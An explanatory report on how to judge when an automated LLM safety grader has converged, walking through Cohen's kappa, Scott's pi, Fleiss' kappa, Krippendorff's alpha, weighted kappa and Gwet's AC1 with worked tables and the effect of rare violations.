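# Using Cohen's kappa and related statistics to decide when an automated safety grader has converged

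## Automated safety graders and what it means for one to converge

An automated safety grader is software that reads an AI model's response and labels it as either acceptable or a violation of a written policy. Companies that build large language models run graders over thousands of responses at a time and act on the totals. Many graders are language models that follow written instructions. Developers refine these instructions by comparing the grader's labels with those of human reviewers, reading the disagreements, rewriting the instructions and comparing again. At some point the rewriting stops helping. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts the matches two raters would reach by chance, is a standard statistic for recognising that point. The percentage of labels that match is simpler, but it can make a poor grader look very good.

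### From one response to a violation rate

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document published alongside the model, describes a test in which a prompt asked for an injection dose. The target model (the model under test) declined to name the dose but described in some detail how to make an injection safer. A grader has to compare a response like this with a rubric, the written criteria that define each label. Anthropic describes its grading here as "deliberately conservative", and the grader labeled many responses of this kind as violations for their procedural detail even though they discouraged drug use. Anthropic combined these labels with others across 16 policy areas and seven languages, and reported that 94.67% of responses did not facilitate the harm when the model had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), which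 is a violation rate of 5.33%.

That last number depends on a good deal of judgement. A more lenient rubric would have passed the injection answer and made the same model look safer. Rubrics also change between releases. For a new set of tests on influence operations, Anthropic's updated criteria count partial help toward a harmful outcome as harmful, even when the response stops short of the full request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where the main metric is a "safe completion rate", warns that the company's policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores across cards.

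These rates matter because developers base decisions on them. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the decisions that such tests inform include whether a model is ready to deploy and what the next round of safety training should focus on. A grader can also be part of training, where its verdicts are used to reward or penalise the target model's answers.

### Kinds of grader, and the limits of human review

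The crudest grader is a keyword rule, which searches the response for fixed strings such as a stock refusal phrase. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes string matching as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a response is worded in an unexpected way. Such a rule would probably misgrade the injection answer, which contains a refusal followed by the problematic part.

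A trained classifier is a model fitted to many labelled examples so that it outputs a category or a probability. LlamaGuard and WildGuard are two well-known safety classifiers. The training examples determine the policy, so changing it generally requires new examples and another round of training. When a general-purpose language model grades with a rubric, the policy is text in the prompt, which anyone can rewrite in an afternoon. People revise this kind of grader repeatedly, and most questions about convergence concern it. According to Anthropic, its drawbacks are that it can give different answers on different runs, costs more than code-based grading, and needs calibration against human graders.

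The choice of grader can affect a safety evaluation's results. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, compared several automated safety graders on the same answers. LlamaGuard and WildGuard agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The other pairs had kappas of 0.47 and 0.48. Averaged over many responses, the graders still showed broadly the same trends. This supports using them to judge which of two models is safer, but gives much less support for using them to determine whether a violation rate is 2% or 5%.

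The obstacle to having people read every transcript is volume. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for a simple single-turn test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a fairly small test of a coding agent, with 122 prompts run ten times each, or 1,220 transcripts for every model compared. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. At two minutes per task, which is optimistic for a long transcript, one reviewer would need 1,800 hours, or about a working year, and would have to start again with the next version of the model.

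In its developer documentation, Anthropic recommends many questions with slightly lower-quality automated grading over fewer questions graded by hand. This advice is sound if the loss of quality is slight, which has to be measured. Human reviewers therefore still label a sample of responses as a reference for judging the grader, and they spot-check its output afterwards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes this division of labour before a release, with models grading Claude's responses and human review serving as an additional check on accuracy.

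### A table of 1,000 responses

Suppose a human reviewer and a grader independently label the same 1,000 responses, and the human's labels serve as the reference.

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human flags | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Human passes | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement, the share of responses that both raters label the same way, is (30 + 930) / 1,000, or 96%. Prevalence, the share of responses that are violations according to the reference labels, is 50 / 1,000, or 5%.

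The grader's errors show up in three further figures:

- Sensitivity is the share of true violations that the grader flags: 30 / 50, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes: 930 / 950, or 97.9%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are correct: 30 / 50, or 60%. It equals sensitivity here only because the human and the grader happen to flag the same number of responses.

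This grader misses two in every five violations despite its 96% agreement. Nearly all of that agreement comes from the 930 responses that both raters passed, most of which were presumably easy. Real graders show the same pattern. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of safety in mental-health conversations, a grader matched human experts on 77.9% to 86.8% of responses, but kappa was between 0.327 and 0.387.

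The violation rate is misleading in a different way, because the grader's errors can cancel out. The grader flags 50 of the 1,000 responses and so reports the correct rate of 5%, even though 40 of its labels are wrong (20 misses and 20 false alarms). Whether the errors cancel depends on how common violations are. Suppose a safer target model commits violations in only 1% of responses, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Out of 1,000 responses, the grader would catch 6 of the 10 violations and wrongly flag about 21 of the 990 safe responses, so it would report a rate of 2.7%. The reported rate would fall by less than half even though the true rate fell by four fifths.

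Published grader statistics need careful reading because a rate with a standard name does not always use the standard denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked a grader against human experts on 270 responses and found 86.7% raw agreement and 94.4% precision. It also reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, which it describes as the grader missing one violation in ten. But that rate is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses, when it should be divided by the number of violations. The precision figure implies that there were about 195 violations, so the grader missed about 13% of them. Similarly, the "false positive rate" of 3.7% is 10 false alarms divided by all 270 responses. Divided by the roughly 75 safe responses, it is also about 13%.

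The choice of reference labels also matters. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess each of its own conversations for misuse right after responding. The method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1% (a specificity of 99%). Because the reference was another automated system, this sensitivity measures how well a cheaper check can stand in for the stronger classifier, but not how well either matches human reviewers.

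### Reliability and validity

A grader is reliable if it gives consistent answers, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A developer can test reliability without human labels. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which uses statistics from educational testing, puts this test first. The developer varies the wording of the grader's prompt, and compares the grader with people only if its scores stay consistent. Testing validity requires evidence from outside the grader. *LLJ Cards* (2026) uses a definition from measurement theory, in which a grader's scores are valid when one can meaningfully interpret them in relation to the concept the grader is meant to assess.

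A grader can be consistent and still be wrong. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly consistent. A grader that passes everything is just as consistent, and it would reach 95% raw agreement on the 1,000 responses above, but it would catch no violations.

Chen and colleagues also measured the gap in graders that people might deploy. They had seven graders judge whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording or format and should have left the verdict unchanged. Others were small changes that should have altered it, such as widening the population a claim covers or removing a hedge. Human annotators decided which edits should alter the verdict. In settings where the graders were at least 90% steady under harmless edits,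 verdicts held after 94.5% of those edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have altered them. These figures concern scientific claims, and there is no reason to expect the same ones for safety policies. Still, a safety grader that reacts to the tone of a response but misses one added operational detail would have this profile, and repeating its runs would not reveal the problem.

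The literature uses "reliability" and "validity" loosely. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats reliability as an umbrella term that includes "judgment validity", which it measures with accuracy and kappa, among other things. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) holds that both properties need to be assessed in the context of a particular application. That seems right for safety, where a grader may handle requests about weapons well and conversations about self-harm badly.

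Agreement with human labels is evidence that a grader is valid, but that evidence is only as reliable as the labels. If the reviewers misread the policy, a grader that matches them perfectly will make the same mistakes.

### A working definition of convergence

Developers' guidance recommends comparing graders with human experts but gives little detail on when to stop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends calibrating graders closely until there is "little divergence" between human and model grading, after which occasional human review is enough. The wellbeing guide recommends reporting the agreement between graders and humans, and lists missing human validation as a common fault. Neither document gives a numerical threshold for acceptable divergence, and the field has no single agreed definition of convergence for graders.

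In this report, a grader has converged when its agreement with the reference labels is adequate and further revision no longer changes that agreement by more than sampling error. Sampling error is the variation in measured agreement due to which responses were sampled for labelling.

A grader has converged only if it has stopped improving and performs well enough for its purpose. A grader that stays at 60% sensitivity through five rewrites has stopped improving, but it hasn't converged if 60% is too low for its purpose. A grader that scores well after its latest rewrite may still be improving, or the score may be due to chance. With 50 violations in the table, catching one more raises sensitivity by two percentage points, so a gain of that size after a rewrite is very weak evidence of improvement. How much agreement is adequate depends on what the developer will do with the verdicts.

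In machine learning, "converge" more commonly refers to training, which converges once further adjustments to a model's weights barely reduce its error. Revising a rubric usually leaves the grader's weights unchanged, so convergence here requires the grader's agreement with people to level off over successive revisions.

A grader that agrees with itself has not necessarily converged. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) ran three differently worded prompts on the same grader model, which had to sort responses by how the target model had handled the request. The three versions agreed with each other at a mean kappa of 0.747. When one human rater labelled 105 of the responses, the final automated labels matched on 72 of them (68.6%), for a kappa of 0.564. The grader matched 35 of the 38 responses that the human had labelled as compliance, but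 only 5 of the 27 labelled "safe help", which accounts for 22 of the 33 mismatches. A single rater cannot establish whether the human or the grader was right, but more runs of the same grader would not have revealed the disagreement.

Two successive versions of a grader can also give identical labels and both be wrong. If a rewritten rubric left every label in the table unchanged, the old and new versions would agree 100% of the time, and both would miss 20 of the 50 violations. A rewrite can also change individual labels without changing the table's counts. If the new version caught ten violations that the old one missed but missed ten that the old one caught, 20 labels would change and every cell would stay the same. The grader's agreement would have levelled off by the working definition, but the 20 changes would matter to anyone who relies on its verdicts about individual responses.

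## How kappa corrects raw agreement for chance

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published kappa in 1960 as a way to measure agreement between two raters who sort the same items into categories. It compares their raw agreement with chance agreement, the agreement they would reach if they kept their label frequencies but labelled independently of each other. For the table of 1,000 responses, raw agreement is 96% and kappa is 0.58.

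### Deriving the formula

The calculation starts with how often each rater uses each label. In the table, the human and the grader each flag 5% of responses. If the grader's flags were unrelated to the human's, both would flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of responses and both would pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. Chance agreement, written p_e, is the sum of these, 90.5%. Raw agreement, written p_o (for "observed"), is 96%.

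As Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain, 1 − p_e is the agreement beyond chance that two raters could reach, and p_o − p_e is the agreement beyond chance that they did reach. Kappa is the ratio:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

For the table this is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.055 / 0.095, or 0.58.

The same result is easier to interpret as a reduction in disagreement. Independent labelling would produce 95 mismatches in 1,000 responses. The human and the grader had 40, which is 58% fewer, so kappa is 0.58. This is not the percentage of the grader's labels that are correct.

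The grader that always answers "safe" has 95% raw agreement, one percentage point below the real grader. It never flags anything, so chance agreement is (0.05 × 0) + (0.95 × 1), which is also 95%, and kappa is 0. Its kappa is 0 on any sample that contains at least one violation.

Agreement of 96% is much more impressive when the labels are evenly split. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 responses are violations, and the grader catches 480 of them and raises 20 false alarms. There are still 40 mismatches, but chance agreement is only 50%, so independent labelling would produce 500 mismatches. Kappa is 0.46 / 0.5, or 0.92.

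Kappa can also change while raw agreement stays the same. Each row below describes a possible version of the grader, tested on the original 1,000 responses, including the 50 violations.

| Violations caught | False alarms | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 96% | 92.3% | 0.48 |
| 30 | 20 | 96% | 90.5% | 0.58 |
| 40 | 30 | 96% | 88.7% | 0.65 |

The grader's sensitivity doubled from 40% in the first version to 80% in the last, but a developer who watched only raw agreement would conclude that the rewriting had achieved nothing. Kappa reflects the change, though its formula doesn't account for how bad a missed violation is compared with a false alarm. Whether catching 20 more violations is worth 20 more false alarms depends on what the developer does with the flags.

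### Negative and undefined values

Kappa is negative when two raters agree less often than expected by chance. Artstein and Poesio give an example with the same label frequencies as the table, in which two raters agree on 90% of items, slightly less than the 90.5% expected by chance. For a grader that flags 50 of the 1,000 responses, this is the worst possible result because every flag is wrong and every violation is missed, yet kappa is only −0.05.

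When the raters never agree, kappa takes its lowest possible value, −p_e / (1 − p_e). With two labels, this value is −1 only if each rater uses each label half the time. When violations are rare, a serious fault can therefore produce a kappa only slightly below zero. Suppose a software bug reports every flag from the grader as a pass and every pass as a flag. Raw agreement drops from 96% to 4%, which nobody would overlook, but kappa drops to −0.06, which a reader might mistake for random labeling.

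Kappa is undefined when both raters give every response the same label, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of two graders that pass everything, which agree perfectly but have no kappa. A safety team can have the same problem when the target model behaves well and neither the human nor the grader flags a violation in the sample. If the grader instead raises one false alarm, kappa is defined but equals 0. Neither result shows whether the grader can catch a violation, because the sample contained none.

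### Variants for different kinds of labels

Cohen's kappa compares two raters and treats every mismatch as equally bad. Several related statistics relax these limits or define chance agreement differently.

| Statistic | Raters | Label frequencies used for chance agreement | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Each rater's own | A grader against one set of reference labels |
| Scott's pi | Two | Both raters' combined | Two interchangeable human reviewers |
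| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | All raters' combined | A panel of reviewers |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | All raters' combined | Missing or ordered labels |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Each rater's own | Ordered labels, such as severity |

**Scott's pi** (1955) is older than kappa and differs only in how it calculates chance agreement. It pools the two raters' labels and assumes that both draw from the same distribution. Pi equals kappa when the raters flag equally often, as in the table, and is lower otherwise. Suppose the human and the grader still agree on 30 flags and 930 passes, but all 40 mismatches are now false alarms, so that the human flags 30 responses in total and the grader flags 70. Pi stays at 0.579, while kappa rises to 0.582.

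Researchers have long argued about that small rise. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa takes each rater's habits as given, so a systematic difference between raters can raise its value when it ought to count as unreliability. Artstein and Poesio think pi and kappa are both legitimate but serve different purposes. Pi estimates how well the labels would hold up if other people applied the same instructions, while kappa is more informative about whether to trust the labels on which two particular raters agree. They compare the second case to consulting an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst, who will agree less often than like-minded analysts but whose shared recommendation deserves more trust.

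For a safety grader, this suggests using pi or alpha between human reviewers, who are supposed to be interchangeable, and kappa between the grader and the reference labels, which have different roles. The choice seldom changes the result much. Artstein and Poesio report that they had to experiment a lot to find an example in which pi and kappa fell on opposite sides of 0.80, and even then the values were 0.7995 and 0.8013. Hayes and Krippendorff's objection is still a good reason to report how often the grader and the human each flag, since a grader that flags twice as often as the reviewers has a problem that kappa alone won't reveal.

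**Fleiss' kappa** extends the calculation to several raters by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If two of three reviewers flag a response and the third passes it, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the response scores one third. Raw agreement is the average of these scores. Suppose three reviewers label 1,000 responses. All three flag 30, all three pass 930, and they split on 40. If half of the splits have two flags and half have one, 5% of all labels are flags, and chance agreement is again 90.5%. Raw agreement is 97.3%, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.72.

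Fleiss' kappa is misleadingly named. It pools the labels of all raters, so with two raters it reduces to Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, as Klein (2018) points out in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*. Papers often report it simply as "kappa". Cohen's kappa can also be generalised to more than two raters, but this requires a record of which rater gave which label.

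**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, with a correction for small samples. For two raters with unordered labels and plenty of data, it is almost the same as pi; for the 1,000-response table it is 0.58. Its main advantage is that it can use incomplete data. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) includes an example with four raters and 12 items, where 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing. The calculation drops only one of the remaining labels, because its item has no other label to pair it with, and gives an alpha of 0.743.

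Safety teams often have data like this, because reviewers work through partly overlapping batches. Klein cites evidence that when labels are missing completely at random, using the incomplete items gives less biased results than discarding them, but knew of no studies of other cases. If reviewers tend to skip long or distressing transcripts, the missing labels are probably concentrated among the hard ones, and no coefficient will recover them.

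Alpha can also account for the order of the ratings, so that confusing neighbouring levels counts for less than confusing distant ones. This can change the result a great deal. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles described a political candidate, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.48 when the ratings were treated as unordered categories and 0.76 when their order was included, because most disagreements were only one step apart.

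### Weighted kappa on a severity scale

Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, makes the same kind of allowance for two raters. Suppose a human and a grader rate 100 responses as safe, minor violations or severe violations.

| | Grader: safe | Grader: minor | Grader: severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: safe | 54 | 5 | 1 | 60 |
| Human: minor | 6 | 20 | 4 | 30 |
| Human: severe | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
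| Total | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

They match on 79 responses. Chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%, so ordinary kappa is 0.33 / 0.54, or 0.61.

Weighted kappa assigns a penalty to each kind of mismatch. With linear weights, the penalty is 0.5 for a one-step mismatch (such as minor for severe) and 1 for a two-step mismatch (safe for severe, or the reverse). The table has 20 one-step mismatches and one two-step mismatch, so the average observed penalty is (20 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 100, or 0.11.

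The expected penalty comes from the label frequencies. If the two raters labelled independently, they would be one step apart on 42% of responses and two steps apart on 12%, for an average penalty of 0.42 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 1, or 0.33. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed penalty to the expected penalty, which here is 1 − 0.11 / 0.33, or 0.67.

Quadratic weights square the distance, so the penalty for a one-step mismatch is only 0.25. The observed penalty is then 0.06, the expected penalty is 0.225, and weighted kappa is 0.73. The same 100 pairs of labels have produced values of 0.61, 0.67 and 0.73, so a developer should choose the weights before seeing the results and report them with the value.

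Neither standard scheme fits safety particularly well, because both penalise the grader as much for calling a safe response severe as for calling a severe response safe. Artstein and Poesio note that Cohen's definition doesn't require this symmetry, so a developer who considers missed violations worse could give them a larger penalty, but few readers would know how to compare the result with anyone else's.

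### What counts as a high value

The most widely used labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Label | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | Above 0.80 |
| Substantial | Above 0.60, up to 0.80 |
| Moderate | Above 0.40, up to 0.60 |
| Fair | Above 0.20, up to 0.40 |
| Slight | From 0 up to 0.20 |
| Poor | Negative |

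Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them only as useful benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists reviewed patient records and sorted them into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or absent. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the patients from Winnipeg and 48% of those from New Orleans. Cohen's formula gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair". Landis and Koch did not argue that "substantial" agreement is enough for any particular purpose.

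Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. Artstein and Poesio trace them to his 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. In the version that became standard in computational linguistics, a value above 0.8 indicates good reliability and a value between 0.67 and 0.8 allows tentative conclusions. They add that Krippendorff's description of the 0.67 boundary was "highly tentative and cautious", and that by 2004 he considered even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". According to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of its text-analysis software, in 2019 he advised researchers to reject data below 0.667, to regard 0.8 as sufficient in most cases, and to be stricter when a mistake could endanger someone's life.

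The two scales can rate the same grader quite differently. The kappa of 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard is "substantial" for Landis and Koch but falls just short of Krippendorff's minimum. (His cut-offs are for alpha, but the difference between alpha and kappa is negligible with two labels and a large sample.) The grader in the 1,000-response table, at 0.58, has "moderate" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale and unacceptable agreement on Krippendorff's. Its 60% sensitivity is more useful than either description for deciding whether to rely on it.

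Sampling error makes the labels even less reliable. Klein describes a remedy from the statistician Kilem Gwet, who objected that researchers look up their estimate in a table as if it were exact. Gwet's method calculates the probability that the coefficient lies in each band, then adds them up from the top band downwards. The band where the total passes 95% is the highest one that the data support. An estimate slightly above 0.80 from a small sample would usually end up in a band below "almost perfect".

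This fixes the false precision but not the arbitrary boundaries. Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate level "little more than a black art", and *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching page from the University of York, sensibly ties the level to how people will use the assessment. A kappa of 0.7 might be good enough for tracking a trend between versions of a target model but far too low for automatically suspending users' accounts.

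### Does "chance" describe anything real?

Kappa is often justified as a correction for guessing. In Klein's account, raters are sometimes unsure about an item and may choose a label at random. Some of these guesses will match by luck, which is not evidence that the raters can recognise anything. Subtracting chance agreement is supposed to remove these lucky matches.

The objection is that real raters do not behave this way. A reviewer who passes a plain refusal to explain bomb-making is not guessing. Suppose a reviewer and a grader guess on 100 difficult responses out of 1,000 and know the answer to the other 900. Luck can then account for at most 100 of their matches, yet p_e for the table implies 905. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a confusing response is likely to confuse both raters. Artstein and Poesio acknowledge that this assumption has attracted a lot of criticism.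 If p_e is an estimate of how many matches were lucky, it is much too high, and kappa subtracts far too much.

The usual reply is that p_e is a baseline for comparison, not a theory of how raters behave. Landis and Koch's definition supports this reading. They describe expected agreement as hypothetical, calculated under a chosen set of "baseline constraints", of which independence is one example. Other statistics also use hypothetical baselines. R², which measures how well a model predicts a quantity, compares the model's errors with those from predicting the average every time, and this baseline is accepted even though real forecasters don't predict that way.

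The reply succeeds, at least for the way safety teams use kappa. A developer wants to know whether a grader does better than one that flags at the same rate but can't tell which responses to flag, and p_e is the agreement that such a grader would reach on average. But accepting the reply means we can't describe p_e as luck. It would be wrong to say that 90.5% of the labels in the table matched by accident, or that a grader with a kappa of 0 must be guessing, since the always-safe grader has a kappa of 0 and is perfectly predictable.

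Treating p_e as a baseline also leaves open which baseline to use. The coefficient S, which is older than both pi and kappa, assumes that chance would spread labels evenly over the categories, so with two labels chance agreement is always 50%. S gives the always-safe grader 0.90, which is reason enough not to rely on it here. S also rises if the developer adds a category that nobody uses. For the 1,000-response table, an unused "unclear" label would raise it from 0.92 to 0.94. Hayes and Krippendorff prefer a baseline in which labels are unrelated to the responses, regardless of who assigned them, which means estimating chance agreement from pooled label frequencies, as pi and alpha do. Gwet's AC1 uses another estimate of chance agreement and behaves very differently when violations are rare.

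Whichever baseline a developer chooses, beating it is a low standard. Cohen wrote in 1960 that knowing merely that kappa is beyond chance is "trivial", and Hayes and Krippendorff argue that what matters is whether the remaining disagreement is tolerable for the decisions that depend on the data. A grader with a kappa of 0.2 on a large sample is almost certainly not ready to use, even though it is almost certainly better than chance.

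When a developer revises a grader against a fixed set of labelled responses, the human's label frequencies stay the same, so the expected chance agreement, p_e, changes only if the grader flags more or less often. On a new set of responses, the human's label frequencies and the grader's flag rate can both change, so the same grader can have a different kappa even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

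## What rare violations do to kappa

Two raters can agree on almost everything and still have a kappa close to zero. This happens mostly when one label is rare, as violations usually are for a safety grader. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) described this as one of two paradoxes. Researchers have since disagreed about whether this is a flaw in kappa, and have proposed several replacements.

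### The two paradoxes

The first paradox is high agreement with low kappa. In an example from Klein, two raters sort 125 items and agree that 118 belong in the common category. Of the other seven, one rater puts two in the rare category and the other rater puts the remaining five there. Raw agreement is 94.4% and kappa is −0.02. Klein finds this counterintuitive and thinks two other coefficients, at 0.89 and 0.94, arguably represent the data better.

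That depends on what the rare category is. If it is "violation", the two raters flagged seven responses in total and never the same one. A kappa near zero describes this fairly, while the 94.4% agreement is misleading. Seven flags are too few to show that the raters can't recognise violations, but the sample contains no evidence that they can.

The second paradox concerns label frequencies. Two pairs of raters each agree on 60 of 100 items, but their kappas differ by a factor of two:

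| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Both pass | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 54% | 0.13 |
| Second pair | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 46% | 0.26 |

The raters in the first pair flag similar numbers of items (60 and 70), while those in the second pair flag 60 and 30. Similar rates raise chance agreement, which lowers kappa. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, argues that most researchers would want the first pair to score higher, and Klein remarks that kappa seems to penalize raters for agreeing on label frequencies.

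The second pair's higher score is justified, though. In the first pair, B flags 75% of the items that A flags and 62.5% of the items that A passes, so B's label has little to do with A's. In the second pair, B flags 42% of the items that A flags and 12.5% of those that A passes. B flags too few items by A's standard, which is a fault worth reporting, but its flags predict A's much better than in the first pair.

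### One grader at three prevalences

The first paradox matters more for safety graders. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and a developer tests it on three sets of 10,000 responses with different shares of violations.

| Prevalence | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 250 | 92.5% | 50.0% | 0.85 |
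| 5% | 450 | 50 | 475 | 94.8% | 86.7% | 0.61 |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 0.25 |

In the middle row, the human flags 5% of responses and the grader flags 9.25%. Chance agreement is (0.05 × 0.0925) + (0.95 × 0.9075), or 86.7%. Their actual agreement exceeds chance by about 8.1 of a possible 13.3 percentage points, so kappa is 0.61.

The grader is equally good at recognising violations in all three rows, and its raw agreement even rises slightly as kappa falls sharply. But the ratio of correct flags to false alarms drops. The grader catches 18 violations for every false alarm at 50% prevalence, but at 1% it raises 5.5 false alarms for every violation it catches.

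The general relationship follows from the definition of kappa. If π is prevalence and f is the share of responses that the grader flags, then

kappa = 2π(1 − π)(sensitivity + specificity − 1) / [π(1 − f) + f(1 − π)]

As violations become rarer, the numerator shrinks towards zero but the denominator does not, because the grader still flags about 5% of safe responses. Kappa therefore approaches zero as prevalence does for any grader with a specificity below 100%.

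Errors in the reference labels make kappa fall more steeply as violations become rarer. Gwet calculates the expected kappa between two raters who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. They agree on 82% of items at every prevalence, but their kappa is 0.64 at 50%, 0.25 at 5% and 0.07 at 1%. If one rater made no mistakes, kappa at 5% would be 0.43.

Kappas from test sets with different prevalence therefore can't be compared. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 has a kappa of 0.70 on a balanced set. That is higher than the 0.90/0.95 grader's 0.61 at 5% prevalence, although the 0.85 grader is worse at both catching violations and passing safe responses. At 5% prevalence, the 0.85 grader's kappa would be only 0.31. Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, argues that accuracy, precision, recall and related measures are also not meaningful for comparing algorithms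 unless the researcher strictly controls both prevalence and how often each algorithm flags.

A fixed threshold has the same problem, because it is lenient on a balanced set and very demanding when violations are rare. Suppose a developer requires a kappa of at least 0.80, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.90. On a balanced set, the grader can wrongly flag 100 of every 1,000 safe responses and still qualify. At 5% prevalence it can wrongly flag about 17, and at 1% only 3 or 4.

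### Does the fall in kappa reflect anything real?

An analyst who reviews flagged responses would find the grader much less useful at 1% prevalence, and kappa reflects this. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls from 95% to 49% to 15% across the three test sets. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* makes a similar argument in epidemiology. It stresses that kappa depends strongly on prevalence, but relates kappa's value to how much misclassification weakens a measured association between two conditions. It concludes that kappa can, in some circumstances, indicate validity as well as reliability.

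To know whether the grader itself has improved, a developer needs a measure that stays the same when the test set changes. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), which discusses datasets assembled by automated detectors, argues that sensitivity and the false-positive rate carry over from one pool of data to another, but precision does not. If so, a developer could measure sensitivity and specificity on a balanced set and use the formula above to calculate kappa at any other prevalence.

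That works only if the safe responses in the two sets are about equally difficult. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector whose precision at 2% prevalence was 11.7% when all the non-attacks were ordinary benign activity. Precision fell to 7.6% when 27% of the non-attacks were hard cases, and to 3.9% when all of them were. Prevalence was the same each time, so the false-positive rate must have changed. A safety grader that rarely flags cooking questions may often flag questions about medication, and a single specificity figure averages over whatever mixture the test set contains.

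### Testing the remedies

The table below applies the main alternatives to the 0.90/0.95 grader at each prevalence, and to a grader that labels everything safe.

| Statistic | 50% | 5% | 1% | Always-safe grader at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.36 | Undefined |
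| Agreement on violations | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Agreement on safe responses | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

**Prevalence-adjusted kappa** is 2p_o − 1, where p_o is raw agreement. With two labels, it equals the coefficient S. The adjustment only rescales raw agreement, so it always ranks graders in the same order. An adjusted kappa of 0.90 is equivalent to 95% raw agreement and gives no additional reason to trust a grader.

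**Gwet's AC1** has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement as 2P(1 − P), where P is the average of the two raters' flag rates. This is never more than 50% and approaches zero as flags become rare, whereas kappa's chance agreement approaches 100%. Gwet argues that the correction for chance should shrink when most items fall in one cell of the table, and that raters with high sensitivity and specificity should get a high coefficient whether the trait is rare or common. AC1 meets the second requirement. For Gwet's two raters, each with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, it is 0.64 at 50% prevalence and 0.78 at 1%.

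This stability can mislead a developer choosing between graders. Both AC1 and prevalence-adjusted kappa rank the always-safe grader, which catches no violations, above the one that catches 90% of them. At 5% prevalence, the human flags 5% of items and the always-safe grader flags none, so their average flag rate is 2.5% and chance agreement is 2 × 0.025 × 0.975, or 4.9%. The always-safe grader's AC1 is (0.95 − 0.049) / (1 − 0.049), or 0.947, compared with 0.939 for the other grader. Its prevalence-adjusted kappa is 0.900, compared with 0.895.

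This rules out both kappa and AC1 as the main measure of a safety grader. Gwet describes agreement coefficients as broad summaries and says that specific questions need suitably modified statistics. AC1 is still reasonable for checking whether two reviewers usually give the same label to incoming items, a question for which a kappa near zero is misleading. When violations are rare, however, AC1 is so close to raw agreement that reporting raw agreement would be simpler.

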